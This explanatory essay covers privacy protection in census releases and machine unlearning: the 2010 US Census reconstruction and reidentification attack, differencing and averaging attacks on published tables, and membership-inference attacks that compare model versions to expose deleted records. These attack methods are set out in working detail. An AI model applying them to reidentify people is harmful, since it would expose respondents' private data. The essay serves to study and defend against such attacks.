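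Swapping still had practical advantages. McKenna and Haubach note that it needs only the data file, simple programming and a source of random numbers. Every table made from the swapped file agrees with every other, and totals for large areas barely change. The European handbook advises agencies to explain their methods but withhold the exact settings, which intruders could use to undo the protection. However, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, data users who could not follow the code or the technical explanations for the 2020 Census saw the Bureau's efforts at transparency as the opposite.

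These advantages depend on swapping few households. Abowd and Hawes compared the 2010 method with a heavier version and with differential privacy, assuming an attacker who already had accurate names, ages and sexes:

| | 2010 swapping | Heavier swapping | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents correctly reidentified | 75.5% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
| Average error in a county's count of children | 0 | 256 | 10 |

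The zero comes from the rule that kept the number of children on every block exact. Heavier swapping protected more people, but made the counts much less accurate than differential privacy did. The Bureau's 2021 comparison, however, reported that even very high swap rates had almost no effect on reidentification, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on how the experimenters set up the swaps and the attack.

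Swapping may not need a secret rate. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) analyses it as a form of differential privacy that leaves certain counts exact. The protection from swapping would then come from the random choice of households, and an agency could publish both the rate and a limit on what the swapped data reveals. The limit would not cover what people can learn from the exact counts.

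Unlearning algorithms can be defended in a similar way. Running gradient ascent on one person's emails takes a tiny fraction of the computing that retraining does, and leaves the model usable for everyone else. A company that keeps its parameters private also blocks quantisation and most of the retraining attacks, which benefits the person who asked for the removal. But this protection ends if the company publishes the model or someone steals it. A company that says it has unlearned someone's data should therefore say whether the claim would still hold if the parameters became public. It can do so without revealing its list of blocked names, which it has good reason to keep secret because it would identify the people who asked to be forgotten.

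## How the 2010 US Census was reconstructed from its own tables

The Census Bureau made all the 2010 Census tables from one confidential file, which had a record for each of the 308,745,538 people it counted. The Bureau had already swapped some households in this file but still considered the records too revealing to publish. Researchers who wanted microdata got a 10% sample with some values altered. Yet the Bureau published 180 sets of tables made from the whole file, and most of these sets included figures for individual blocks.

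To test the assumption that tables are safer than records, Abowd and colleagues ran a reconstruction attack, which works back from published statistics to the individual records behind them. They used 34 of the table sets, containing about 5 billion of the 150 billion statistics, and tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. Data users already knew that something like this was possible. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) quotes a state demographer who said users could build a file of individual records from past censuses' tables, and that it was "just a pain in the neck".

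### One resident in South Dakota

One person lived on a certain block in Yankton, South Dakota, in 2010. No single table gives all five facts about this person, but three tables give them between them:

- Table P8, which counts residents by race, has one White resident and nobody else.
- Table P12A, which counts White residents by sex and age, has one man aged 25 to 29.
- Table P7, which counts residents by race and Hispanic origin, has one non-Hispanic person.

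The confidential file therefore contains a record for a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29 on this block. Anyone who knows who lived there can add his name without special software. The only remaining protection is that the Bureau may have swapped this household, in which case the record describes a single adult who lived somewhere else.

### Sixteen people in Alabama

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that four were White, 12 were Black and none were Hispanic. Table P12 counts them by sex and age group, and other tables do the same for White and Black residents separately. Table P14 gives the ages of people under 20 in single years, so it turns the boy aged 15 to 17 in Table P12 into a boy of 17. Together, the tables give these counts:

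| Sex and age | All | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 55–59 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 67–69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female, 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 35–39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 55–59 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Female, 70–74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Female, 75–79 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

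Only one list of 16 records fits these counts. A neighbour who knows that a 68-year-old man lives on the block can therefore be certain that the file describes him as non-Hispanic White. Guessing from the block's majority, the neighbour would have said he was Black. The neighbour can learn this from the tables only because they include the man's record.

The attack reveals less about the three women aged 55 to 59, because the tables show that one is White and two are Black but not which is which. Even a perfect reconstruction therefore leaves some people unidentified. Of the 16 residents, 11 are unique by sex and age group, and of those only the man aged 67 to 69 differs from the block's majority.

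### Turning tables into equations

Larger blocks need a computer. For each block, let $x_{s,a,r,h}$ be the unknown number of residents of sex $s$, age group $a$, race $r$ and ethnicity $h$. The block tables distinguish two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 races or combinations of races, and two ethnicities, which makes $2 \times 38 \times 63 \times 2 = 9{,}576$ unknowns. Every published count $T_k$ is the sum of the unknowns it covers, a set that can be called $C_k$:

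$$\sum_{(s,a,r,h)\in C_k} x_{s,a,r,h} = T_k, \qquad x_{s,a,r,h}\in\{0,1,2,\dots\}.$$

In the equations for the Alabama block, the unknowns for all men aged 67 to 69 add up to 1, and the unknowns for all Hispanic residents add up to 0. Since no unknown can be negative, the published count of zero Hispanic residents means that half of the 9,576 unknowns must be 0. Small blocks are easy to reconstruct partly because most of the counts in their tables are zero.

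This kind of problem, with linear equations and whole-number answers, is called an integer program. Abowd and colleagues gave the equations to a commercial solver, Gurobi, and kept the first solution it found for each area. They ran the attack both with block tables alone and with added tables for census tracts, which each contain many blocks. The tract tables list ages in single years, so the solver could use them to assign an exact age to each record.

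Tables P12 and P14 together give the number of males and females in each of 38 age groups on every block. Every valid solution therefore has the correct block, sex and age group. Solutions can differ only in race, ethnicity and exact age within a group.

### How far two reconstructions can differ

The solver's first solution may not be the only one. For example, a block might have two men, aged 32 and 47, one of whom reported being White and Black and the other White and Asian. The tables give the ages of everyone who reported more than one race and count each combination of races, but they don't show which ages go with which combinations. The solver could therefore assign either combination to either man, and both reconstructions would fit every table.

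Abowd and colleagues used a second integer program to calculate each block's solution variability, an upper limit on the share of its records that can differ between two valid reconstructions. When solution variability is zero, only one set of records fits the tables, so the reconstruction must match the confidential file.

In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction was consistent with the published tables. These blocks were mostly small, with about 22 residents on average, compared with about 114 in the rest. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records in any valid reconstruction could differ from the confidential file when ages were grouped. An attacker can calculate all this from the published tables, and so can tell which blocks have only one solution.

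An earlier version of the attack used 32 table sets and found a single solution in 65% of blocks. Abowd and colleagues later added two sets that count people by race, for all ages and for adults. Adding these sets raised the number of people whose records the attack recovers with certainty by 14.3 million.

The reconstruction recovers the file as it was after swapping, which can differ from what people told the census. Abowd and colleagues also compared the reconstruction with the edited file, which holds the answers before swapping. With ages in groups, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the edited file, compared with 96.4% of the records in the swapped file. With exact ages, only 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched. On blocks with fewer than ten people, which the Bureau had swapped most heavily, the match rate was 74.0% for both the reconstruction and the swapped file. Turning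 records into tables had therefore added almost no protection there beyond what swapping provided.

### Putting names to the records

To attach names to the reconstructed records, Abowd and colleagues simulated two attackers, each with a file of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The first had poor data, which the Bureau had bought from four commercial companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37.1% of its records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. The second had high-quality data, which Abowd and colleagues made by taking the identity, block, sex and age of 276 million people from the edited file, leaving out race and ethnicity.

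The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and exact age as a person in the named file, then tries age groups for anyone still unmatched. Each record can match only one person.
2. The attacker copies the race and ethnicity from the record to the person. This is a putative reidentification.
3. The Bureau compares the result with the person's true answers. If everything agrees, the reidentification is confirmed.

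The table compares the attack's precision, the share of putative matches that were confirmed, with the precision of guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity.

| | Commercial data | High-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Putative reidentifications | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed reidentifications | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
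| Precision of the attack | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Precision of guessing | 45.9% | 76.6% |

Nationally, guessing did better than the commercial attacker and almost as well as the high-quality one. Abowd and colleagues accept this and say national rates are hard to interpret as evidence of a breach. Most Americans lived on blocks where most people shared their race and ethnicity, so guessing and the attacks were both usually right about them.

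### The people whom guessing misses

The strongest evidence for a breach concerns 3.4 million people on blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Each was the only person of their sex and age group on the block and did not have the block's most common race and ethnicity. The high-quality attacker found a match for 2.42 million of them, and 2.30 million of those matches (95%) were correct. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5% of the people matched, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right for 20%.

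The 95% precision excludes the other 0.95 million people, whose blocks had no record in the swapped file with the right sex and age. Swapping protected these people, and the attack correctly identified about 68% of the whole group. Better data on names and ages mainly helped the attacker find more people. With the commercial data, precision was also 95%, but the attacker identified only 560,000 people.

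An outsider could not pick out this group exactly, because Abowd and colleagues defined it by people's true answers. The outsider sees only the reconstructed race, and swapping sometimes puts a minority record where a member of the majority lives. Earlier results in Abowd and Hawes allow a rough estimate across all blocks. Of every 100 people unique by sex and age, the high-quality attack correctly labelled about 14 as different from their block's majority and wrongly labelled another three to six that way. An attacker who trusted these labels would be right roughly 70% to 83% of the time, which is well below 95% but much better than guessing.

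The attack was also accurate for many people who were not unique. Abowd and colleagues counted 23.8 million people who differed from the majority on blocks with fewer than 100 residents. The attack's precision for these people was above 50%, and at least 32.6 percentage points higher than proportional guessing.

Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, though some people may not mind if a stranger learns theirs from census data. They did not try to reconstruct households, but they argue that someone who added the household tables could learn about same-sex marriages, adopted children or homes with more occupants than the lease allows. Such facts are harder to guess from the neighbours, so the attack's advantage over guessing would probably be larger.

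### Ten reconstructions of one tract

Krishnamurty Muralidhar, of the University of Oklahoma, objects that a single reconstruction proves little when many others fit the same tables. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, studied a census tract in Laramie County, Wyoming. Thirteen non-Hispanic Black men aged 25 to 29 lived there, on nine different blocks. The tract tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29, but not who lived where. The number of ways to assign these ages to the men is

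$$13 \times 792 \times 10 \times 3 \times 1 = 308{,}880.$$

Muralidhar then made ten valid reconstructions covering all 338 men aged 25 to 29 in the tract, and matched each one to an invented file of names with exact ages. The putative reidentification rates were between 76% and 81%. But on average, two reconstructions gave the same record the same name only 16% of the time, and no record got the same name in all ten. He argues that if someone claimed to have identified a respondent, the Bureau could refute the claim by producing another equally valid reconstruction that named someone else.

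Jarmin and colleagues reply that an attacker doesn't need exact ages. All 308,880 assignments put a Black man aged 25 to 29 on the same blocks, and differ only in whether he is, say, 26 or 28. They also point out that Muralidhar grouped races into seven categories, although the block tables have 63, and overlooked the tables that give children's ages in single years. One of his examples was a block of 450 people, while the average inhabited block had 50.

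The reply is convincing for people who are the only one of their sex and age group on their block. On each of 26 blocks in Muralidhar's tract, only one man was aged 25 to 29. Matching by age group would have picked out the same man in every reconstruction, but Muralidhar required the ages to agree within a year, so many of these matches failed. His objection is still valid for people who share their sex and age group with others on the block. Another of his blocks had ten men in this age group, four of them Black, and sex and age group alone cannot determine which four.

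Muralidhar also complained that outsiders could not check the results, because both attackers' files were confidential or hard to obtain. The Bureau has since published the programs and public data needed to repeat the reconstruction and calculate its solution variability. Checking the confirmed reidentifications still requires the confidential answers.

### Matches that chance would produce

The Bureau first gave detailed results as evidence in lawsuits over its plan to use differential privacy. According to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), the worst case was 238 million putative reidentifications, of which roughly 180 million, or 58% of the population, were confirmed. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".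 The results did not include a comparison with guessing.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, focused their criticism on this omission in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau reported that 46% of reconstructed records matched a real one exactly. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated a population with random ages and sexes, and found that random guesses would match somebody on the block more than 46% of the time. They also calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. If chance could produce matches at these rates, the Bureau had not shown that its tables revealed anything.

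Jarmin and colleagues found a serious flaw in the simulation. It chose blocks in proportion to their population, guessed a sex and age, and recorded a success if anyone on the block fitted, so one resident could count as a success many times. Always guessing "a woman of 50", the most common combination in 2010, would score 57%, although such women were less than 1% of the population. In the Bureau's comparison, each real record could match only once. If a reconstruction contains the records A, A, B and C, and the true file contains A, B, D and D, there are two matches.

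This answers the claim about ages but not the one about race. The 77.8% is almost the same as the 76.6% that the Bureau later reported for its own guessing test with high-quality data. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the early headline figure proved little without a comparison. The later analysis of people who differed from their neighbours made a stronger case for a breach.

### Guessing from noisy tables

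Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried the same kind of guessing on a trial version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had released with the new protection, random noise. He assumed that each adult had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This reached 75% precision for 98% of people and needed only an address. The Bureau's attack on the original tables had also reached 75%, but for 85% of people, and it needed their age and sex as well. For the 11% who lived on blocks where everyone had the same race and ethnicity, guessing was right virtually every time.

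Francis concludes that either the noise fails to protect people or the Bureau does not regard such inferences as breaches. He favours the second explanation because the Bureau has said that its tables should allow such inferences. On this view, the Bureau made swapping look like a failure by counting inferences that it considers acceptable.

Jarmin and colleagues reply that this guess is always wrong about people who differ from their block's majority, the people the attack exposes. They add that Francis grouped results by how uniform the blocks were, while the Bureau grouped them by block size, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The 11% may also be too high, because the Bureau had filled in the whole records of nearly 6 million people by copying from relatives or neighbours, and because swapping made blocks look more uniform than they were.

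Francis's criticism of the average is fair, and Abowd and colleagues later accepted its factual basis. But when the Bureau ran its attack on the noisy tables, precision for the most exposed people fell from about 95% on the old tables to 22%, close to the precision of proportional guessing. Francis had suspected that the attack would work about as well on both.

A team led by Christopher Kenny disagreed with the Bureau about what counts as a disclosure. They predicted the race of voters in North Carolina from their surnames and the census tables for their blocks, and found that the noise did not make the predictions worse. They proposed measuring privacy loss by comparing what an attacker could infer about someone before and after the release. By that measure, a voter loses privacy if the new tables help a stranger guess their race correctly, whether or not the voter's own record contributed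 to the tables.

Jarmin and colleagues answer that some of the people registered to vote there in 2021 had lived elsewhere in 2010, so the predictions about them must have come from other people's data. Their answer relies on the leave-one-out comparison, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that definition of disclosure. They consider this definition the best available, but admit that no way of measuring disclosure risk meets all their requirements.

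### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, published in January 2025, also points out that the share of records an attacker can recover measures absolute risk, meaning how certain the attacker can be about someone. Differential privacy controls absolute risk only under strong assumptions about what the attacker already knows. A successful attack on the 2010 tables is therefore evidence against the 2010 method, but it does not by itself show that differential privacy was the right replacement.

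The Department of Commerce banned noise in June 2026, but this did not settle the dispute. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and other computer scientists warned that the ban would lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The Association of Public Data Users reported in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that even critics of the Bureau's 2020 methods have expressed deep concerns about the order.

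The 2010 tables were already coarsened, but Table P14 gave single years for some of the ages that Table P12 grouped. The order makes coarsening the Bureau's main tool, so the Bureau will have to check all its tables for combinations like this.

### What an unlearning test should combine

The Bureau's 2010 rules prohibited a file that listed a 68-year-old White man on a particular block, but allowed a set of tables from which anyone could work out the same record. A developer makes a similar mistake by checking a model's answers one at a time. Suppose a company has unlearned Susan's address and tests for any answer that contains both her name and the full address. The model might still name her street, her two next-door neighbours and their house numbers, 12 and 16. Each answer would pass the test, but together they would show that Susan lives at number 14. A better test would let the tester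 ask many questions and combine the answers, and would treat an address worked out this way as strictly as one given in a single answer.

The rest of the attack is harder to transfer to a trained model because it depended on exact constraints. Each published count was the true total of certain records in one file, so every solution had to match all the counts. A model's answers may contradict each other or the training data. It may put Susan at number 14 in one conversation and number 41 in another, and there is no equation to determine which answer, if either, came from a real document.

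Because the census also had a fixed number of people on each block and a fixed list of 9,576 possible descriptions, Abowd and colleagues could prove that only one set of records was possible. Nobody can do this for a model. An attacker who gets the same address from a hundred different prompts may still be seeing a repeated mistake, and has to check it against another source. There is also no calculation that shows a developer how many people remain exposed, whereas there was one for the census's 6.2 million inhabited blocks.

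An attacker may also not need to match a model's output to names, because a memorised line about Susan often already includes her name. The commercial attacker missed many people at this step because its file of names was poor.

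## What repeated releases and successive model versions reveal

Two published totals can each describe a large group and still expose a few people when a reader subtracts one from the other. Statisticians call this differencing. Suppose an agency never publishes a count below 5. It releases figures for a ward, and later for a school catchment area that covers the whole ward except one short street, Mill Lane:

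| Area | Adults | Adults who receive a disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ward | 1,204 | 87 |
| School catchment area | 1,201 | 84 |
| Difference (Mill Lane) | 3 | 3 |

Both releases follow the rule, but together they show that all three adults on Mill Lane receive the benefit. A developer who removes someone's data from a model creates a similar pair, because anyone with both the old and new versions can compare results from before and after the removal.

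### Checking a release against earlier ones

One precaution is to avoid overlapping areas. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* explains that the Scottish census used a single set of output areas, its smallest zones, because with two overlapping sets, readers could subtract one area's figures from another's to get figures for places below the minimum size.

The United States has detailed rules for researchers who analyse confidential records in secure centres. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) uses the term "implicit sample" for the group that remains after a subtraction, and requires it to pass the same tests as a published group, including a minimum of three people or firms. In one of its examples, a researcher reports that a sample has 100 firms, of which 48 have employees and 30 are large. These figures do not show how many large firms have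 employees. If the researcher adds that 27 do, the sizes of the other groups follow by subtraction:

| Group | Calculation | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Large, no employees | 30 − 27 | 3 |
| Small, with employees | 48 − 27 | 21 |
| Small, no employees | 100 − 30 − 21 | 49 |

The three large firms without employees just meet the minimum. If the researcher had reported 28 instead of 27, the remaining group would have had two firms and fallen below it.

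Researchers must look for implicit samples in their current request, their earlier requests and other published data. The handbook says that nobody can always know every earlier release from the same records, so the Bureau also limits the volume of output. A disclosure officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from one sample, counting earlier requests. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board decides on requests that exceed this limit or whose sample has fewer than 30 people or firms per estimate. According to the handbook, a slight change to a sample between releases may also create an implicit sample that prevents the Bureau from releasing the new results. Honoring a deletion request changes a training set in the same way.

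For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) let users build their own tables online, so staff could not compare every table with every other. It used cell key perturbation, in which each person's record has a permanent random number and software adds up the numbers of everyone in a cell. If three people have the numbers 17, 52 and 88, their cell key is 157 in every table where they alone make up a cell. The software uses the key and the count to look up a small change to the count, called noise, so the same group always gets the same noise. This changes about 14% of the cells in a typical table. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that a user who subtracts one cell from another gets the real difference plus two sets of noise, and so cannot be sure that a difference of one is a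 real person.

The US Census Bureau can no longer choose this method for new products. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), the bureau's leaders interpret the Commerce Department's ban on noise as covering random perturbation, though they may still round numbers up or down at random.

### Averaging away the noise in TableBuilder

Giving the same group the same noise prevents a user from learning anything by repeating a question, but the user can still ask different questions that have the same true answer. Asghar and Kaafar's *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) exploited this weakness in the algorithm behind TableBuilder, an online tool of the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) for making census tables. The algorithm adds a random whole number between −r and r to each count and hides very small counts.

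Suppose 40 people in a suburb belong to four age groups, A to D, with 8, 9, 11 and 12 members. There are seven ways to divide the four groups into two parts. With r set at 2, the tool might return these counts:

| First part | Second part | Counts returned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 9 and 30 | 39 |
| B | A, C, D | 10 and 30 | 40 |
| C | A, B, D | 11 and 30 | 41 |
| D | A, B, C | 11 and 29 | 40 |
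| A, B | C, D | 18 and 25 | 43 |
| A, C | B, D | 18 and 21 | 39 |
| A, D | B, C | 19 and 20 | 39 |

Every part contains a different set of people, so each count has its own noise. The sums average 40.1, which rounds to the true total of 40. If the suburb also has one resident over 90, the tool will report that age group as zero. The attacker can add the group to one part of each division and repeat the calculation. The new average will be close to 41, and subtracting 40 reveals the hidden resident.

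Four groups allow only seven divisions, but ten allow 511. An average over $k$ divisions has a variance of

$$\frac{2r(r+1)}{3k}.$$

With $r = 2$ and $k = 200$ this is 0.02, so the typical error is about 0.14, and rounding almost always gives the true count.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar ran the algorithm on invented data with 107 categories instead of attacking the real census data. They recovered every count from 200 divisions per category, including six that the algorithm had hidden, and 104 of the 107 from 50 divisions. With r raised to 5, they recovered 93% of the age counts in an extract from the 1994 US census, using 250 divisions.

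An attacker could also work out r, the most that noise can change a count, when it was secret. Adding the counts of men and women in a group and subtracting the count for the whole group leaves only the noise from the three counts. That noise can total at most 3r, so a result of 5 shows that r is at least 2, and repeating this for many groups soon gives the exact value.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) disputed the threat in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019), calling academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It argued that nobody could reconstruct the entire census database through TableBuilder because the tool does not contain it, and added that staff monitor how people use the tool. But Asghar and Kaafar do not claim to reconstruct the whole database, and say it is unclear how anyone could. The ABS's argument does not affect their narrower claim that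 averaging recovers hidden counts.

The next month, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019) said that the agency had worked with Kaafar's team and introduced measures against the weakness, some of which it had not disclosed to them. Outsiders cannot easily judge these undisclosed measures. The agency had told Asghar and Kaafar about others, including a limit on each user's queries and checks of usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar doubted that these would be enough, because 100 queries per category removed most of the noise when r was 2, and an attacker's queries can look like ordinary research.

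Asghar and Kaafar show more generally that noise of a fixed size eventually fails. Averaging $t$ answers shrinks the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{t}$, so an agency has to increase the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ to keep the same protection.

### Subtracting one model from another

Suppose a company's model predicts salaries by averaging its ten training records, which gives 50,000. One person asks for deletion, the company retrains on the other nine records, and the model now predicts 45,000. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the remaining nine to 405,000, so the person whose record was deleted earned 95,000. Neither version reveals this salary alone, but comparing the two does, even though the company carried out the deletion perfectly.

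Linear regression, which predicts an outcome from several characteristics, can expose a whole record. Let $\theta$ and $\theta^-$ be the model's parameters before and after retraining, $X_r$ the table of the remaining people's characteristics, and $x$ and $y$ the deleted person's characteristics and outcome. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares,

$$X_r^\top X_r\,(\theta - \theta^-) = x\,(y - x^\top\theta).$$

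An attacker who can estimate $X_r^\top X_r$, for instance from public data about similar people, can calculate the left side. The first entry of $x$ is normally the constant 1, so the first entry of the left side is the old model's prediction error for the deleted person. Dividing the other entries by this error gives the person's characteristics, and adding the error to the old model's prediction gives the person's outcome.

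Larger models have no such formula, so attackers use statistical tests. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2021) and Bertran and colleagues (2024) for attacks that infer or reconstruct deleted records from the difference between the two versions. Chen and colleagues' attacker has a record and wants to know whether the developer deleted it. The attacker gives the record to both versions, collects the probabilities they assign to each possible answer, and passes these to a classifier trained to recognise deleted records.

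Certified unlearning does not address this attack. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that its guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and their own audit examines only the unlearned model. Exact retraining meets the guarantee perfectly, but in the salary example the retrained model exposes the person.

### People who asked for deletion and people who did not

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, extended the attack to sort records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used in training. They looked only at the probability that each version gives to the correct answer, and used both the difference and the sum of the two probabilities. Three invented records show why the attacker needs both:

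| Record | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Retained | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Never used | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.40 |

Subtracting one model version's reading of a record from the other's separates a deleted record from one that was retained or never used, as in a differencing attack on tables. Adding the two readings separates a retained record from one never used, because two readings give a steadier signal than one, as in the averaging attack.

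Most of their tests used image classifiers, but they also fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, to sort text into categories. They then removed 2% of the training texts. The table gives the share of records that each attack put in the right group. Guessing among three equal groups would be right about 33% of the time.

| Unlearning method | Data | Fu and colleagues' attack | Chen and colleagues' attack, adapted to three groups |
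|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | Short sentences | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| Gradient ascent | Short sentences | 68.5% | 56.0% |
| Negative preference optimisation | Short sentences | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| Exact retraining | News articles | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent | News articles | 59.5% | 47.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation | News articles | 66.0% | 60.6% |

Exact retraining gave less protection than the approximate method in three of the four comparisons. Retraining gave slightly more protection in the fourth, which tested negative preference optimisation on news articles. Fu and colleagues suggest that approximate methods leave some influence of the deleted records in the model, so those records look more like retained ones.

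These figures probably overstate the danger for a commercial chatbot. The model correctly classified 99% of its training sentences but only 46% of new ones, and such overfitting makes it much easier to detect which sentences a model was trained on. The model also reported a probability for each category. In a separate test on images, the attack became less accurate when deleted records were a small minority of the candidates, as they would be in practice.

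Unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for deletion, as Hayes and colleagues had found with a different test. Fu and colleagues ran an older membership test on an image classifier before and after exact retraining. It recognised 82% of the retained images as training data before, and more than 90% afterwards. (The paper gives the later figure as 90.65% in one table and 92.65% in another.) They attribute the increase to a model fitting the remaining records more closely when it is trained without the deleted ones. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because a test that called every image training data would score 100%. Their own attack provides better evidence, because it also has to reject images that the model never saw. With exact retraining on the same dataset, its F1 score for retained images, which penalises both missed images and false alarms, was 81%.

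### Old versions that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes a model's parameters for download cannot take them back. If the developer later unlearns Alice's data and publishes a corrected version, people who download only the new one may learn less about her. Anyone who kept the old version still has whatever it revealed, and the new version can only add to that. Comparing the two versions may also show that someone asked for a deletion.

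Cohen and colleagues accept that deletion cannot undo what other people have already received. A developer can meet their definition of deletion even if publishing the corrected version made it easier to identify the person whose data was removed.

The privacy risk of releasing a new version depends on how many people have the old one and what else changes. If the developer removes only Alice's data, every difference between the two sets of parameters comes from that removal or from random variation in training. If the developer waits to remove it until the next major version, which is trained on millions of new documents, her effect is much harder to isolate. But anyone who downloads the old version in the meantime gets a model that still contains her data.

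The developer of a hosted model, which people use through the developer's website or software, can switch off the old version. Users can still compare the new version's answers with those they saved from the old one, but only if they asked the relevant questions before it was withdrawn. Withdrawal therefore protects Alice from someone who becomes curious about her after the deletion, but not from someone who was already collecting answers about her.

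### Delays, batches and a running total

Suppose 30 people ask for deletion in one month. A developer who updates the model daily may publish 30 versions, each differing from the last by one person's data. Someone who knows when Alice asked can compare the versions from just before and after that date. A random delay would hide which update was hers, but Article 17 of the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay", limits how long the developer can wait.

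A single monthly update would combine all 30 deletions, so in the salary example the comparison would give only the total of the 30 salaries. An attacker who knew the other 29 could still work out Alice's, just as firms that pool their figures can estimate a rival's turnover. The developer would also have to use the same batches of deletions for every product. If one product dropped 30 people's data and another dropped only 29 of those people's, comparing the two would expose the 30th person's data, as comparing overlapping areas does in a census.

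Deleting records in batches offers less protection against someone who already has a record and only wants to know whether the developer deleted it. When Fu and colleagues increased the forget set from 0.1% to 40% of an image dataset, their attack became more accurate, probably because larger deletions changed the model more. Small deletions also offered little protection, since the attack was only slightly less accurate at 0.1% and 0.5%.

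Another option is to show users answers without probabilities. On the short sentences, this reduced the attack's success after exact retraining from 73.7% to 66.3%. A chatbot user can still estimate a missing probability by asking the same question many times. If the developer makes the chatbot always give the same answer to the same prompt, the user can reword the prompt, much as Asghar and Kaafar rearranged the age groups.

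| Defence | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Someone who kept the old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding probabilities | Can estimate them by asking repeatedly | Can calculate them directly |
| Delaying deletions | Can save answers regularly and look for changes | Can compare any two versions |
| Combining deletions | Can test a known record with saved answers | Can test a known record more accurately |
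| Withdrawing old versions | Can compare only answers saved earlier | Is unaffected |
| Limiting cumulative loss with noise | Learns little from any number of versions | Learns little from any number of versions |

Only the last defence works against both kinds of attacker, and it requires the developer to plan for every version in advance. The Census Bureau's limit of 5,000 estimates is a rough form of such accounting, because it includes estimates released in response to earlier requests. Under differential privacy, the limits for separate versions add up, so someone whose data is in 12 monthly models, each with an ε of 1, could have a total ε of 12.

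Cohen and colleagues describe a way to put one limit on the privacy loss from all published versions of a model. The developer updates the model as new data arrives, using a training method that is differentially private for all the versions together. As with a single differentially private model, the developer can ignore deletion requests, so no two versions differ because someone asked for deletion.

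Differential privacy can make a model much less useful. Fu and colleagues used it, with an ε of 5, to train both their original language model and the one retrained without the deleted sentences. The attack's success fell to 34.1%, about the same as guessing, but the model's accuracy on new sentences fell from 46.3% to 31.2%. They preferred dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training. It reduced the attack's success to 49.7% and the model's accuracy to 42.1%, but it doesn't mathematically limit what a better attack could learn.

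## Differential privacy and certified unlearning

Dropout and other defences that developers tune by experiment may fail against an untried attack. Differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal about one person by placing a bound on the leave-one-out comparison. Certified unlearning uses nearly the same bound to compare an unlearned model with one trained without the deleted data.

### What ε allows an attacker to infer

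A differentially private procedure adds random noise, so the same data can lead to different outputs. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the procedure. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

for every such pair, in either order, and every set of outputs $E$. If δ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the person's real record as with a substitute. A positive δ allows for rare exceptions. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, explain why designers usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one complete record at random would meet the definition with an ε of zero and a δ equal to that fraction.

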